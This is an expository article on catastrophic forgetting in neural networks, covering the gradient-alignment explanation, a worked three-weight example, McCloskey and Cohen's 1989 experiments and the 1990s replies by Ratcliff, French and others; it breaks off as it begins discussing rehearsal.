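# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: from McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 experiments to Goodfellow's study and learned value functions

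## Why learning something new can erase something old

Catastrophic forgetting is the large, fast loss of earlier learning that happens when a neural network trains on new data without the old. Its older name, catastrophic interference, comes from the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who reported in 1989 that a small network lost one set of addition facts within a few rounds of practice on another. This happens because many facts depend on the same numbers in the network, so training on one fact changes those numbers for all of them.

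### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes an output, for example a score for each possible label. *Deep learning*, a 2015 review in *Nature*, compares the weights to knobs that set the machine's behaviour, and puts their number at hundreds of millions in a typical system of the time.

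Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are. That measure is the loss, a single number that is zero when every output matches its target and grows as the outputs miss by more. For each weight one can calculate how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount, and the list of all these numbers is the gradient. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, recalculates, and moves again. A small constant, the learning rate η (eta), sets the length of the step. With w for the weights and ∇L for the gradient of the loss L, one step is

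w → w − η ∇L(w)

Gradient descent computes each update only from the examples in use at that moment. It adjusts any weight that can reduce the loss on those examples, even if something the network learned earlier depends on that weight.

Most networks have layers of hidden units between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result called its activation. The pattern of activations across a layer is the network's internal representation of the input. Usually this representation is distributed, meaning that many units help represent each input and each unit helps represent many inputs. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, explain the benefit with days of the week. If Tuesday and Thursday have very similar activation patterns, they have very similar effects on the rest of the network, so whatever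 it learns about one carries over to the other. This is how networks generalize to cases outside their training data. But a new fact about Tuesday also carries over to Thursday when it is false of Thursday.

### Sequential and interleaved training

The usual way to avoid the problem is interleaved training, which repeatedly presents a mix of examples from everything the network has to learn, so the weights gradually move towards values that suit the whole collection. In sequential training, the network learns one set of data until it gets it right, then trains on another set alone.

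McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, compared two ways of teaching a network about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. The network had already been trained on a small set of facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. When they presented the penguin repeatedly by itself, the network learned the new facts quickly, but it also began to output that all animals, and to a lesser extent all plants, could swim and could not fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples at the same learning rate, the network took far longer to learn the new facts but lost hardly any of the old ones. McClelland and colleagues argue that when a network learns in small steps over mixed examples, weight changes that agree add up and those that conflict cancel.

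Training their network on the penguin alone made its answers about birds much worse. The only answers that improved, and only slightly, were those about fish, which can do everything a penguin can. The same weight changes caused both effects, and a short calculation gives the condition for each.

### What one step on B does to A

Let A be the old task and B the new one, with losses L_A and L_B. A gradient step on B changes the weights by −η ∇L_B. If the step is small, the effect on L_A is close to what a straight-line approximation predicts: take each weight's change, multiply it by the slope of L_A with respect to that weight, and add up the results. This gives

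change in L_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results. If the inner product of the gradients is positive, the step on B also lowers the loss on A, and if it is negative, the step raises that loss. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define the first case as transfer between the two examples and the second as interference. This inner product is the pair's gradient alignment. It stays the same when A and B are swapped, so to this approximation, if a step on B raises the loss on A, a step on A also raises the loss on B.

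A weight contributes to the sum only if it matters to both tasks. Interference therefore requires shared weights, and so does transfer.

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) examines how forgetting depends on the conflict between tasks in networks built of resistors. After learning task A, the networks learned a second task, which ranged from a copy of A to its exact contradiction, with opposite targets for the same inputs. When the second task was a copy, the two tasks' gradients aligned, and the extra training left performance on A intact or slightly better. Forgetting was worst for the contradiction, where the gradients pointed in opposite directions, and the intermediate tasks fell in between.

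### Two patterns and three weights

Forgetting is easy to understand when two tasks contradict each other, because no set of weights could satisfy both. But it also happens when the tasks are compatible, even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

For example, a linear unit with three weights multiplies each of its three inputs by the corresponding weight and outputs the sum. Pattern A is the input (1, 1, 0) with target 1, and pattern B is (0, 1, 1) with target −1. The loss is half the squared error, where the error is the target minus the output. Each gradient step then adds η × error × input to the weights, where η is the learning rate, so the weight whose input is zero doesn't change and the other two change by equal amounts.

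The weights start at (0, 0, 0). Training on A raises the first two together until they sum to 1, at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output for B is then 0.5, when it should be −1. Training on B alone lowers the second and third weights by 0.75 each, until they sum to −1, at (0.5, −0.25, −0.75). The unit's output for B is now correct, but its output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

The network forgets A even though it has room for both patterns. The weights (1, 0, −1) give exactly 1 for A and exactly −1 for B. Training on B lowers the second weight, so the first weight would have to rise to keep A correct, but training on B never changes the first weight because the first input is zero in B. French's *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991) made the same point about networks with hidden units, where a single new input can disrupt everything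 learned before even though the network is far from its theoretical storage capacity.

Interleaved training finds the joint solution. With the weights at (0, 0, 0), the errors are 1 for A and −1 for B, so a step on both together adds η × (1, 1, 0) and subtracts η × (0, 1, 1). The two changes to the shared middle weight cancel, leaving η × (1, 0, −1), a step straight towards the weights that solve both.

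Switching back and forth between full training on A and full training on B also works, more slowly:

| Stage | Weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After A | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After B | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 | −1 |
| After A again | (0.875, 0.125, −0.75) | 1 | −0.625 |
| After B again | (0.875, −0.0625, −0.9375) | 0.8125 | −1 |
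| Limit | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 |

The error on the neglected pattern halves at every switch, from 1.5 after the first stage to 0.75, 0.375 and then 0.1875. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) give the general theory. Training a linear model to convergence on one task moves its weights to the nearest point that solves that task. When two tasks alternate, the cosine of the angle between them determines how fast the weights approach a joint solution. The error here halves because patterns A and B are 60 degrees apart, and the cosine of 60 degrees is one half.

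The angle also affects how much the network forgets in a single pass. Evron and colleagues prove that learning a second task causes no forgetting of the first, whatever the labels, if and only if the angles between them are all 0 or 90 degrees. In the example, an input such as (0, 0, 1) is at 90 degrees to A because they have no active entry in common, so learning it changes only the third weight and the output for A stays at 1. Tasks at 0 degrees involve the same input directions, so fitting one also fits the other. Forgetting from one pass peaks between these two angles. These results assume that some set of weights solves every task at once. The resistor experiment broke that assumption, which is why tasks with identical inputs produced the worst forgetting there.

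Compatible tasks can still cause severe forgetting. Evron and colleagues also construct long sequences of jointly solvable tasks, each visited once, after which the model has lost almost everything it knew about the earlier ones. If the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or at random, the forgetting shrinks towards zero.

### Where the formula gives zero

There is a problem with applying the gradient formula to the two patterns, because the unit has already learned A when training on B begins. The error on A is then zero, so ∇L_A is zero, and the formula predicts that the first step on B will not change the error on A.

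With η = 0.1, the first step lowers the second and third weights by 0.15 each, so the output for A drops to 0.85 and L_A rises from 0 to 0.01125. A straight-line approximation does not capture this rise because A's loss is flat at its lowest point and curves upwards in the directions that change A's output. By the second step, A has an error again and its gradient opposes B's. The formula now predicts a rise of 0.018, but the true rise is 0.0252 because of the curvature.

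Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact formula for forgetting in linear models. If A was fully learned, the forgetting that B causes equals half the squared change in output, averaged over A's inputs. For the two patterns, that is half of 0.75², or about 0.28. Because the change is squared, any change in the outputs for A adds to forgetting, whatever its direction. If B's target had been +1, learning A would have moved the output for B halfway to its target, which is transfer. Finishing B would still have pushed the output for A past its target, to 1.25.

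Forgetting is harder to calculate in deep networks because training also changes the hidden representations. Störk finds that predictions based on the curvature at the moment A was learned have a correlation of only about 0.4 with actual forgetting in some deeper networks. Averaging the curvature along the straight line between the weights before and after training on B restores the exact result. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) defines forgetting as the rise in the first task's loss after training on the second. It finds that a given movement of the weights causes less forgetting where that loss is broad and gently curved.

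French noted that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it as quickly as one trained 100 times. The flat bottom also explains this, because once the linear unit's output for A equals its target, the gradient is zero and further repetitions don't change the weights.

The formula can also be used to reduce forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes removing from each new step the part that lies along the stored gradients of old tasks, so that the step's inner product with them is zero. This eliminates the first-order damage to those tasks. The remaining damage comes from curvature and is proportional to η², so it is small for small steps but can add up over many of them.

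### Overlap and generalization

In a network with hidden units, the final layer receives hidden activations instead of raw inputs, so two very different inputs can still interfere if they activate the same units. French measures this representational overlap by averaging the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 0.3. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of zero, so the weights from the hidden layer to the output can be used for both without conflict.

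This overlap determines only how far an update spreads, and the spread can help, as it did when learning about the penguin affected the fish. French's proposal that interference is directly proportional to overlap is therefore too simple as a general law. Without overlap, however, learning one item can neither help nor harm another. A look-up table stores each item in its own slot, so adding a new entry never erases an old one, but the table returns nothing for an item it has not stored.

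The underlying difficulty is called the stability-plasticity problem, a name that French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, traces to Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg in 1987. A learning system has to be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough that the new information does not destroy the old. In a network with shared weights, the obvious ways of increasing one reduce the other.

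Riemer and colleagues object to treating forgetting purely as a problem of protecting old learning. A network that keeps its tasks in separate weights forgets little, but it also loses the help that old learning could have given with future tasks. They would rather train networks so that gradients align when examples have something in common and don't interfere when they have nothing in common.

### Rewards, policies and value functions

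The same mechanism operates in networks that learn by acting. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program playing a video game, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a numerical score called a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions or, in a language model, to produce outputs. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. Agents commonly learn it by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the reward received and the estimate for the next state. When a neural network computes these estimates, all states share its weights, so an update for one room of a game can change the estimated value of another room that the agent left long before.

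## McCloskey and Cohen's addition and word-list experiments

McCloskey and Cohen published their experiments in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), a chapter in a book series on the psychology of learning. Their subject was human memory. In the 1980s, psychologists were modeling reading, grammar and recall with small neural networks, which they called connectionist or parallel distributed processing models. Most of these models learned by interleaved training. McCloskey and Cohen thought sequential training was closer to how people meet new material, so they tried it on one network that learned sums and another that learned pairs of words.

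### A network for adding digits

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, built a copy of the first network from a prepublication version of the chapter. By their account, it had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, for a total of 2,600 weights. Twelve input units represented the first digit of a problem, twelve represented the second, and the last four represented the operation, since McCloskey and Cohen used the same design for multiplication. Twelve output units represented the tens digit of the answer, and twelve represented the final digit.

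Each digit switched on three neighbouring units in its group of twelve. Zero used the first three units, 1 used the second to the fourth, and so on up to 9, which used the last three. Digits that differed by one therefore had two active units in common, digits that differed by two had one, and digits further apart had none. Two similar problems show how much this coding made them overlap:

| Problem | Units for first digit | Units for second digit | Units for tens digit of answer | Units for final digit of answer |
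|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 = 04 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 + 3 = 05 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 |

Counting the unit for the plus sign, the two inputs share six of their seven active units, and the answers share five of six.

McCloskey and Cohen trained the network by backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient in a network with hidden units, which works backwards through the layers from the output errors. The learning rate was 0.25, and the targets were 0.9 for output units that should be on and 0.1 for those that should be off. When they drew problems at random from all the sums of the digits 1 to 9, the network learned the whole set, and it learned the products as well. It therefore had enough weights for the task, so a lack of them does not explain its later failures.

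### From the ones facts to the twos facts

McCloskey and Cohen trained the network sequentially, starting with the 17 ones facts, which are the sums 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. They trained it on these until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. Then they trained it on the 17 twos facts alone, from 2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and from 1 + 2 to 9 + 2, and tested it on both sets after each pass. They compared this procedure to the way a child learns addition.

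An output pattern rarely equals the pattern for any answer exactly, so McCloskey and Cohen compared it with the patterns for all the possible answers and took the closest one as the network's response. Under this rule, which they called "best match", an output could be some way off its targets and still count as correct, as long as no other answer's pattern was nearer.

Even so, the score on the ones facts collapsed. Hetherington and Seidenberg, citing the manuscript, report 57% after one pass through the twos and 30% after two. Later accounts of the chapter put the score at 20% within the first five passes and about 1% after five more, and by the fifteenth pass the network answered none of the ones facts correctly. Meanwhile, it learned the twos without difficulty.

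Two of the problems, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, belonged to both sets and had the same answer in each. McCloskey and Cohen found that the first passes of training on the twos disrupted even these problems, although the training set still included them. The disruption came from training on the other fifteen twos facts, which changed weights that these two depended on, rather than from a conflict between old and new answers. The network took some time to recover.

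McCloskey and Cohen averaged their results over only two runs, but the effect is easy to reproduce. Hetherington and Seidenberg ran their replication five times, leaving one of the two shared problems out of each set so that the sets of 16 did not overlap. The number of correct ones facts fell from 16 to 8.6 (54%) after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 (18%) after five, close to the original figures. In ten further runs, however, the loss was slightly less complete. The network still answered 12.5% of the ones facts correctly after 40 passes through the twos, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's answered none correctly after 15.

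Hetherington and Seidenberg also measured the output error by summing the squared differences from the targets over all 24 output units. The average error on the ones facts rose from 0.038 to 0.734 after one pass and to 1.41 after five. A unit at 0.1 that should be at 0.9 adds 0.64 to this sum, so the average error after one pass was about what a single wrong unit would produce. An error of that size is enough to change many answers, because 04 and 05, for example, differ in only two units.

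After 40 passes the average error was 1.73. Under this coding, a network that answered every ones fact with a number one too high would have an average error of about 1.8. The network may have begun to treat 1 as 2, which the coding would lead one to expect because six of the seven active inputs in 1 + 3 had just taken part in learning that 2 + 3 is 5. The figure doesn't prove this, since other mixtures of mistakes could produce the same average and a few of the answers were still correct.

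### Lists of paired words

McCloskey and Cohen had no human forgetting curve for arithmetic to compare with the network's, so they turned to a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood. People in that experiment first learned an A–B list of pairs, each made up of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal". They then learned an A–C list, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives. This design measures retroactive interference, the damage that later learning does to earlier learning, by testing recall of the first list at several points while people practise the second.

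People gradually forgot some of the A–B list. *The Importance of Modeling for the Future of Molecular Studies of Learning* (O'Reilly and McClelland, 2000) redraws the curve from McCloskey and Cohen's chapter, with tests after 1, 5, 10 and 20 trials on the second list. When recall of the A–C pairs had levelled off, people could still give more than half of the B words.

McCloskey and Cohen's network for this task had two groups of inputs, one for the A word and one for the list. The list input indicated whether the correct answer was the B word or the C word. This made the two lists compatible, and the network learned both when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them during training. When they trained it on A–B first and then on A–C alone, A–B recall fell almost to zero before the network got any A–C pairs right. After an amount of A–C practice that left people still able to recall about half of the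 first list, the network recalled almost none of it. When tested on the B words, it tended to produce something resembling the C word.

A trial for a person and a pass for a network involve different amounts of learning, so the number of trials is a poor basis for comparing the two curves. It is fairer to compare them at the same level of A–C learning, where the gap is even wider. People still remembered more than half of the first list when they had nearly finished learning the second, whereas the network had lost the first list when it had barely started on the second. This is probably partly because an old answer becomes wrong once the output moves far enough away from it, while a new answer becomes right only once the output is close to one particular pattern.

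O'Reilly and McClelland trace the interference to the A word, which both lists share. If "window" goes with "reason" on the first list and "locomotive" on the second, the network has to make the connections from "window" to "locomotive" stronger than those from "window" to "reason". The inputs indicating which list was in use should in principle have let the network keep the two answers apart. But the units for the A word were active for both lists, so training on the second list (A–C) changed their weights too.

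McCloskey and Cohen used these results to distinguish ordinary from catastrophic interference. They did not object to "the mere occurrence of interference", since people show it too. They expected some interference whenever new learning changes weights that old learning depends on, and more of it as the new learning continues. They used "catastrophic" for the nearly complete loss within a few trials that occurred with sequential training but not when they trained on everything together. The two kinds of interference differ in size and speed, but McCloskey and Cohen set no numerical threshold between them.

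### Attempts to reduce the interference

By later accounts, McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, trained longer on the A–B list, froze some of the weights, and replaced the targets of 0.1 and 0.9 with 0 and 1. None of these changes reduced the interference to an acceptable level.

The network's success with interleaved training had already shown that it had enough capacity, which is what extra hidden units provide. Hetherington and Seidenberg tried 13, 25 and 50 hidden units on the addition facts and got much the same result each time.

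A lower learning rate looks more promising, because each step then disrupts earlier learning less. O'Reilly and McClelland list a fast learning rate as one of the two main causes of interference, along with overlap between representations. In their example, a single weight rises when an input is active and falls when it is not, and the input is active 70% of the time. At a learning rate of 1, the weight reflects only the most recent trial. At 0.1 it fluctuates, and at 0.005 it settles smoothly near 0.7, the true average.

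That works because the active and inactive trials are mixed. Suppose instead that a weight of this kind has settled on an old value and now receives only a new one. If each step moves it a fraction ε of the remaining distance, then after n steps

share of the old value left = (1 − ε)ⁿ

share of the new value learned = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The fraction of the old value left in the weight and the fraction of the new value it has acquired always add up to 1. With a learning rate ε of 0.1, the weight is halfway to the new value after about 7 steps, and with ε at 0.005 after about 138, but in both cases half of the old value is gone. A lower rate slows forgetting and learning equally, so if training continues until the network knows the new list, it remembers the old list no better. Likewise, the three-weight unit described earlier reaches the same final weights at any sufficiently small learning rate.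 People do better than this trade-off allows, since their scores on the two lists add up to well over 100%.

As with French's overtrained associations, overtraining adds little because learning stops once the outputs equal their targets. Each unit in these networks passes its total input through an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. A unit can therefore match targets of 0.1 and 0.9 exactly, but targets of 0 and 1 always leave a small error, so longer training keeps making the weights larger. Changing the targets did not solve the problem either in McCloskey and Cohen's tests, even though larger weights might be expected to be harder to overturn.

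A network can still forget old items when some of its weights are frozen, because its output for an old item depends on all the weights between that item's input and the output units, and the unfrozen ones must change enough to produce the new answers. Freezing every weight would fully preserve the first list, but the network could not learn the second.

### Why the interference had seemed mild

Researchers already knew that new learning could disturb old learning in a network with distributed representations. McCloskey and Cohen wrote that their colleagues sometimes described this problem as if it were "mild and/or readily avoided", and suggested that it had received so little attention for that reason.

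The usual way of training also hid the forgetting. Hetherington and Seidenberg mention two well-known models of the period that learned to turn the spelling of English words into their sounds. Both had all the words available throughout training. A step on "have" might worsen the pronunciation of "gave", but further training on "gave" would soon correct it. Researchers who trained their networks this way saw small errors that went away with practice, a small drawback compared with the generalization that shared weights made possible. Only someone who stopped presenting the old items and later tested them would have seen how large the damage could become. Roger Ratcliff independently ran such a test with models of recognition memory and found a similar loss.

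### A claim about people and a claim about machines

McCloskey and Cohen wrote that this sort of disruption looks like "a significant problem" to the extent that one wants to use connectionist networks to model human learning and memory. They argued that people forget gradually, and in experiments on word learning almost never lose the earlier material completely. People also learn one thing after another, without constant practice on everything they already know. A network that needs such practice to forget as gradually as people do is therefore a poor model of human memory.

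Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the results of the simulations but disputed the second premise. They pointed out that schoolchildren do not finish the ones before starting the twos. Textbooks tend to order problems by the size of the sum and keep old problems in the exercises when they introduce new ones. They also found that the network relearned the ones facts it had lost faster than it learned new facts, so it had not erased them entirely. The first objection is a good one for arithmetic but has less force for the word lists, because Barnes and Underwood's subjects did learn one list and then the other, and still remembered more than half of the first.

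O'Reilly and McClelland accept both premises but draw a different conclusion about the brain. They argue that no single network can both learn individual events quickly and extract general patterns well, because keeping events apart requires separate representations, while finding patterns requires overlapping representations and slow learning. They argue that the brain therefore uses two systems, the hippocampus for individual events and the neocortex for general patterns. On this view, McCloskey and Cohen's network fails as a model of memory because it represents only one of these systems.

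Later researchers in machine learning took a more general claim from the chapter. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of methods for training networks on successive tasks, cites the chapter for the statement that deep networks tend to forget what they knew when they train on something new. The review also begins with people, but as an example of an ability that machines lack. An engineer cares whether the system still performs the old task, not whether its errors resemble human ones.

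The two claims call for different solutions. An engineer who has kept all the old data can mix it with the new and train on everything, though this takes more storage and computing time. That doesn't help a psychologist whose subjects saw the first list only once and then went on to the second. A network that remembered the A–B list perfectly would satisfy the engineer but would still be a poor model of people, who forget close to half of it.

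The engineering claim also needs more evidence than the chapter could provide, because experiments on two small networks with hand-made codes cannot establish how a large network behaves when it learns from photographs or text. Hetherington and Seidenberg similarly described McCloskey and Cohen's simulations and their own as individual points in a very large space of possible architectures, input codings and training schedules.

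## Ratcliff's memory models and the replies of the 1990s

In *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990), Roger Ratcliff tested backpropagation networks on recognition, in which a person studies a list of items and then judges whether each test item was on it. The addition and word-list networks, by contrast, had to produce an answer when given a cue. Ratcliff followed the standard procedures for recognition experiments, presenting items one after another and testing them later. The networks quickly forgot items they had learned well, and they did not become steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more. Over the next decade, other researchers found several ways to reduce the forgetting, but some of these made it harder for a network to generalize or to tell old items from new ones.

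### Recognition by copying

Ratcliff built his models on the encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. Each item has to pass through a layer of hidden units, so the network copies an item well only if its weights suit that item. The quality of the copy can therefore serve as a measure of familiarity, with a closer copy suggesting that the network has studied the item before.

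By later accounts, Ratcliff found heavy losses in both small and large networks, even after a single trial with a new item. Networks retained items learned as a group better than items learned one at a time, but still forgot many of the grouped items. Hetherington and Seidenberg thought strictly sequential training was unrealistic for arithmetic, but they did not raise that objection here because recognition experiments do present items in strict sequence, quickly enough to limit rehearsal, and the items are usually unrelated letters or words. Hetherington and Seidenberg took Ratcliff's results to mean that backpropagation in multilayer networks cannot explain recognition memory.

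People usually get better at telling studied items from new ones the more they study. In Ratcliff's models, this ability either declined with learning or went up and down. A linear network with three inputs, three outputs and no hidden units shows how this can happen. If its weights start at zero and it learns to copy A = (1, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 1) by interleaved training, it can also copy every sum and difference of A and B, including A − B = (1, 0, −1), which it has never seen. It still copies (1, 0, 1) badly, as (1/3, 2/3, 1/3), so that item looks new. But once it has learned a third item that is not a combination of A and B, such as (0, 0, 1), it copies every input perfectly and can no longer tell new items from studied ones.

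If such a network has n inputs and has learned k independent items, its squared error on a new pattern pointing in a random direction, as a share of the pattern's squared length, averages

1 − k/n

The error on studied items is zero. Before training, the network copies nothing, so all items look equally new. Learning the first item creates a difference between old and new items, and each further item reduces that difference.

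Ratcliff changed various features of his networks and tried several variants of the model, including one with prior knowledge and one that used context, but none solved the problems.

### How much the network has lost

A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of what it learned. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed measuring what remains by how much faster someone relearns material than they first learned it, a difference called savings. Hetherington and Seidenberg looked for savings in their copy of McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. They trained it for 40 passes through the ones facts, then 40 through the twos, and then on a mixture of ones and threes. If learning the twos had completely erased the ones, the network should have relearned the ones no faster than it learned the threes.

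The network's score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes of retraining and 97.5% after five. Its average error was then 0.11, compared with 0.144 after 15 passes when it first learned the ones.

The network did about as well on the threes during the same five passes, so much of the speed of this recovery must have come from something that helped with both sets, such as general knowledge of how the digits combine. An advantage for the ones emerged only over the first 25 passes, when the network made significantly fewer errors on them than on the threes across ten runs. A control network trained on both sets from the start learned both equally easily. The comparison therefore shows that some knowledge of the ones survived, though less than the jump from 12.5% suggests.

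Hetherington and Seidenberg found a similar recovery in a much larger model that had learned to pronounce 2,897 English words. Twenty trials on "pint" increased its error on "tint", and two trials on "tint" then brought that error below its original level.

They then replaced the strict sequence with five overlapping stages of ten passes each. The network began with the ones alone. The twos, threes and fours joined in turn, and in the fifth stage the fives replaced the ones. After 35 passes without the ones, which amounted to 2,730 trials on other problems, the network still answered 91% of them correctly. In the original sequence, it had answered only 12.5% of them correctly after 640 trials on the twos. The result shows that facts learned alongside others can survive much longer once practice stops. It does not show that a network can learn new facts without practising old ones, since the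 schedule interleaved the ones with other problems for three stages.

Savings are useful only when the old material is still available and there is time to retrain the network on it. The savings can also be small. In one of French's experiments, a standard network needed an average of 330 training cycles to recover a single association, and later work confirmed that forgetting is not always easily reversed. In *Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory*, Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham (1993) extended Ratcliff's first experiment and measured interference by the number of training epochs, or passes, that the network required. By the end of the decade, researchers usually considered both the error right after the new learning and the time needed to relearn the old material.

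### Separating the hidden representations

French blamed forgetting on overlap between representations, so he looked for a compromise between a look-up table and a fully distributed network. Some memory models already had one. Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory typically has a million storage locations and writes each item to about a thousand of them. New items rarely disturb old ones until the memory holds somewhat fewer than 100,000 items. Beyond that point, it starts losing old items and cannot store new ones properly. In ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories, each hidden unit responds only to inputs close to its own position. When the units respond to a wider range of inputs, the representations overlap more and interference increases.

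To get a similar effect in an ordinary backpropagation network, French added a step called activation sharpening. Each time the network sees an item, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pass the input forward and record the activation of each hidden unit.
2. Raise the k most active units slightly and lower the rest.
3. Treat the difference between the old and new activations as an error, and use backpropagation to adjust the weights from the input to the hidden layer.
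4. Pass the input forward again, through to the output, and train the whole network on the output error as usual.

With A for a unit's activation and α for the sharpening factor, the change in the second step is

A → A + α(1 − A) for the k most active units

A → A − αA for the others

French set α to 0.2, so an activation of 0.6 rises to 0.68 if the unit is among the top k, and one of 0.4 falls to 0.32 if it isn't. Over many repetitions, a few units become highly active and the rest become nearly inactive. Training changes each weight leaving a hidden unit in proportion to that unit's activation, so learning a new item barely alters the weights from the nearly inactive units, which older items may depend on.

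He tested this on a network with eight inputs, eight hidden units and eight outputs. The network learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. He then chose one of the original eleven and counted the cycles needed to relearn it. He stopped any run that reached 500 cycles and averaged the counts over 20 runs.

| Units sharpened (k) | Cycles to relearn | Possible sets of k units out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
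| 0 (standard network) | 330 | – |
| 1 | 81 | 8 |
| 2 | 53 | 28 |
| 3 | 175 | 56 |
| 4 | 326 | 70 |
| 5 | 346 | 56 |

French suggested choosing the smallest k that gives more sets of k units than there are items to learn. For this network, which has eight units and eleven items to learn, k is 2, because there are only eight single units but 28 pairs. Larger sets overlap more. Two random pairs share half a unit on average, while two random sets of four share two.

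Robins (1998) points out in *Solutions to the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem* that sharpening speeds up relearning but does not prevent forgetting. When French first tested an old association after the network had learned the new one, at least one output was almost always completely wrong. The formula also does not push two items apart if both activate the same unit most strongly. The patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) had an overlap of 0.3 in the earlier example, and one round of sharpening with k = 1 only reduces it to 0.29.

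French expected sharpening to harm generalization because it forces information about the input through fewer active units, but in 1991 he had not yet measured the loss. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's report on a 1993 workshop, describes simulations in which Stephan Lewandowsky found that sharpening could significantly reduce interference without any loss of generalization. Generalization did suffer when Lewandowsky eliminated the overlap between the ranges of inputs to which different hidden units respond. The loss of generalization therefore depends on how a method separates the representations. McClelland and colleagues went further than this evidence allows when they wrote that reducing overlap dramatically reduces a network's use of shared structure.

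By the time of the workshop, French had found sharpening ineffective on large data sets, because a layer with only a few active units can form too few distinct patterns. He later showed that such sparse patterns could sometimes increase forgetting. He therefore turned to methods that kept many units active but made the patterns differ. One of them, context biasing, exaggerates the difference between the hidden patterns for the current input and the previous one. Like sharpening, it made relearning faster without preventing the initial loss.

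Lewandowsky instead reduced overlap at the input, by coding each feature as −1 or 1 rather than 0 or 1. With zeros and ones, two random patterns both have a 1 in about a quarter of their positions, so their inner product is usually positive. With −1 and 1, matching and differing positions cancel on average, so the patterns are closer to 90 degrees apart, the angle at which linear tasks do not interfere.

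### Pretraining and the network that recognizes everything

Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappeared in networks with relevant prior knowledge. They first trained a network on many items of the same type as those it would later learn in sequence. At the workshop, Hetherington explained that the network then encoded new items with less overlap than an untrained network would, and that interference could be virtually eliminated. He measured interference by savings, which is how quickly the network relearned the old items.

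Another reason to expect pretraining to work is that a network that has seen a good sample of a regular domain already gives nearly the right output for a new item. The error is small, so the weights change little. McCloskey and Cohen's addition network did not have this advantage when it moved on to the twos, because it had seen only sums containing a 1, which is too narrow a sample to show how addition works in general.

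This also explains why pretraining fails for arbitrary associations. Earlier word pairs don't help a network predict that "dax" goes with "regal", so it has to make large changes to learn each new pair. Sharkey and Sharkey (1995), in *An Analysis of Catastrophic Interference*, found the same limit through formal analysis and simulation. They concluded that interference can disappear entirely if the items come from a learnable function rather than from arbitrary associations, provided the network learns either a representative training set or enough sets one after another.

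But they found that the cure could produce the opposite failure, which they called catastrophic remembering. A network that has learned the general function responds correctly even to items it has never seen, so its responses can no longer be used to tell which items it has studied. For an encoder, the general function is to copy the input, and the small linear network could copy any input after learning three independent items. Pretraining an encoder until it copies everything well would therefore protect the old items, but the network could no longer distinguish them from new ones, as a recognition test requires.

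This failure is serious for a model of memory, because people can understand a sentence and still know that they have not heard it before. It matters less for a network that labels photographs, which should label new pictures correctly but does not need to distinguish them from the ones in its training set.

Sharkey and Sharkey found that networks with more localized solutions could tell old from new, but that new training sets easily disrupted them. They proposed the Hebbian Autoassociative Recognition Memory, which provably avoids both problems. It is essentially a look-up table built from neural units. It needs a lot of memory, but they calculated that the other proposed solutions needed at least as much.

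### Rehearsing on the network's own answers

Rehearsal mixes some old items into the training on new ones. Ratcliff had already tried versions of it, as had Hetherington and Seidenberg with their overlapping schedule. Robins investigated how little old material was enough.

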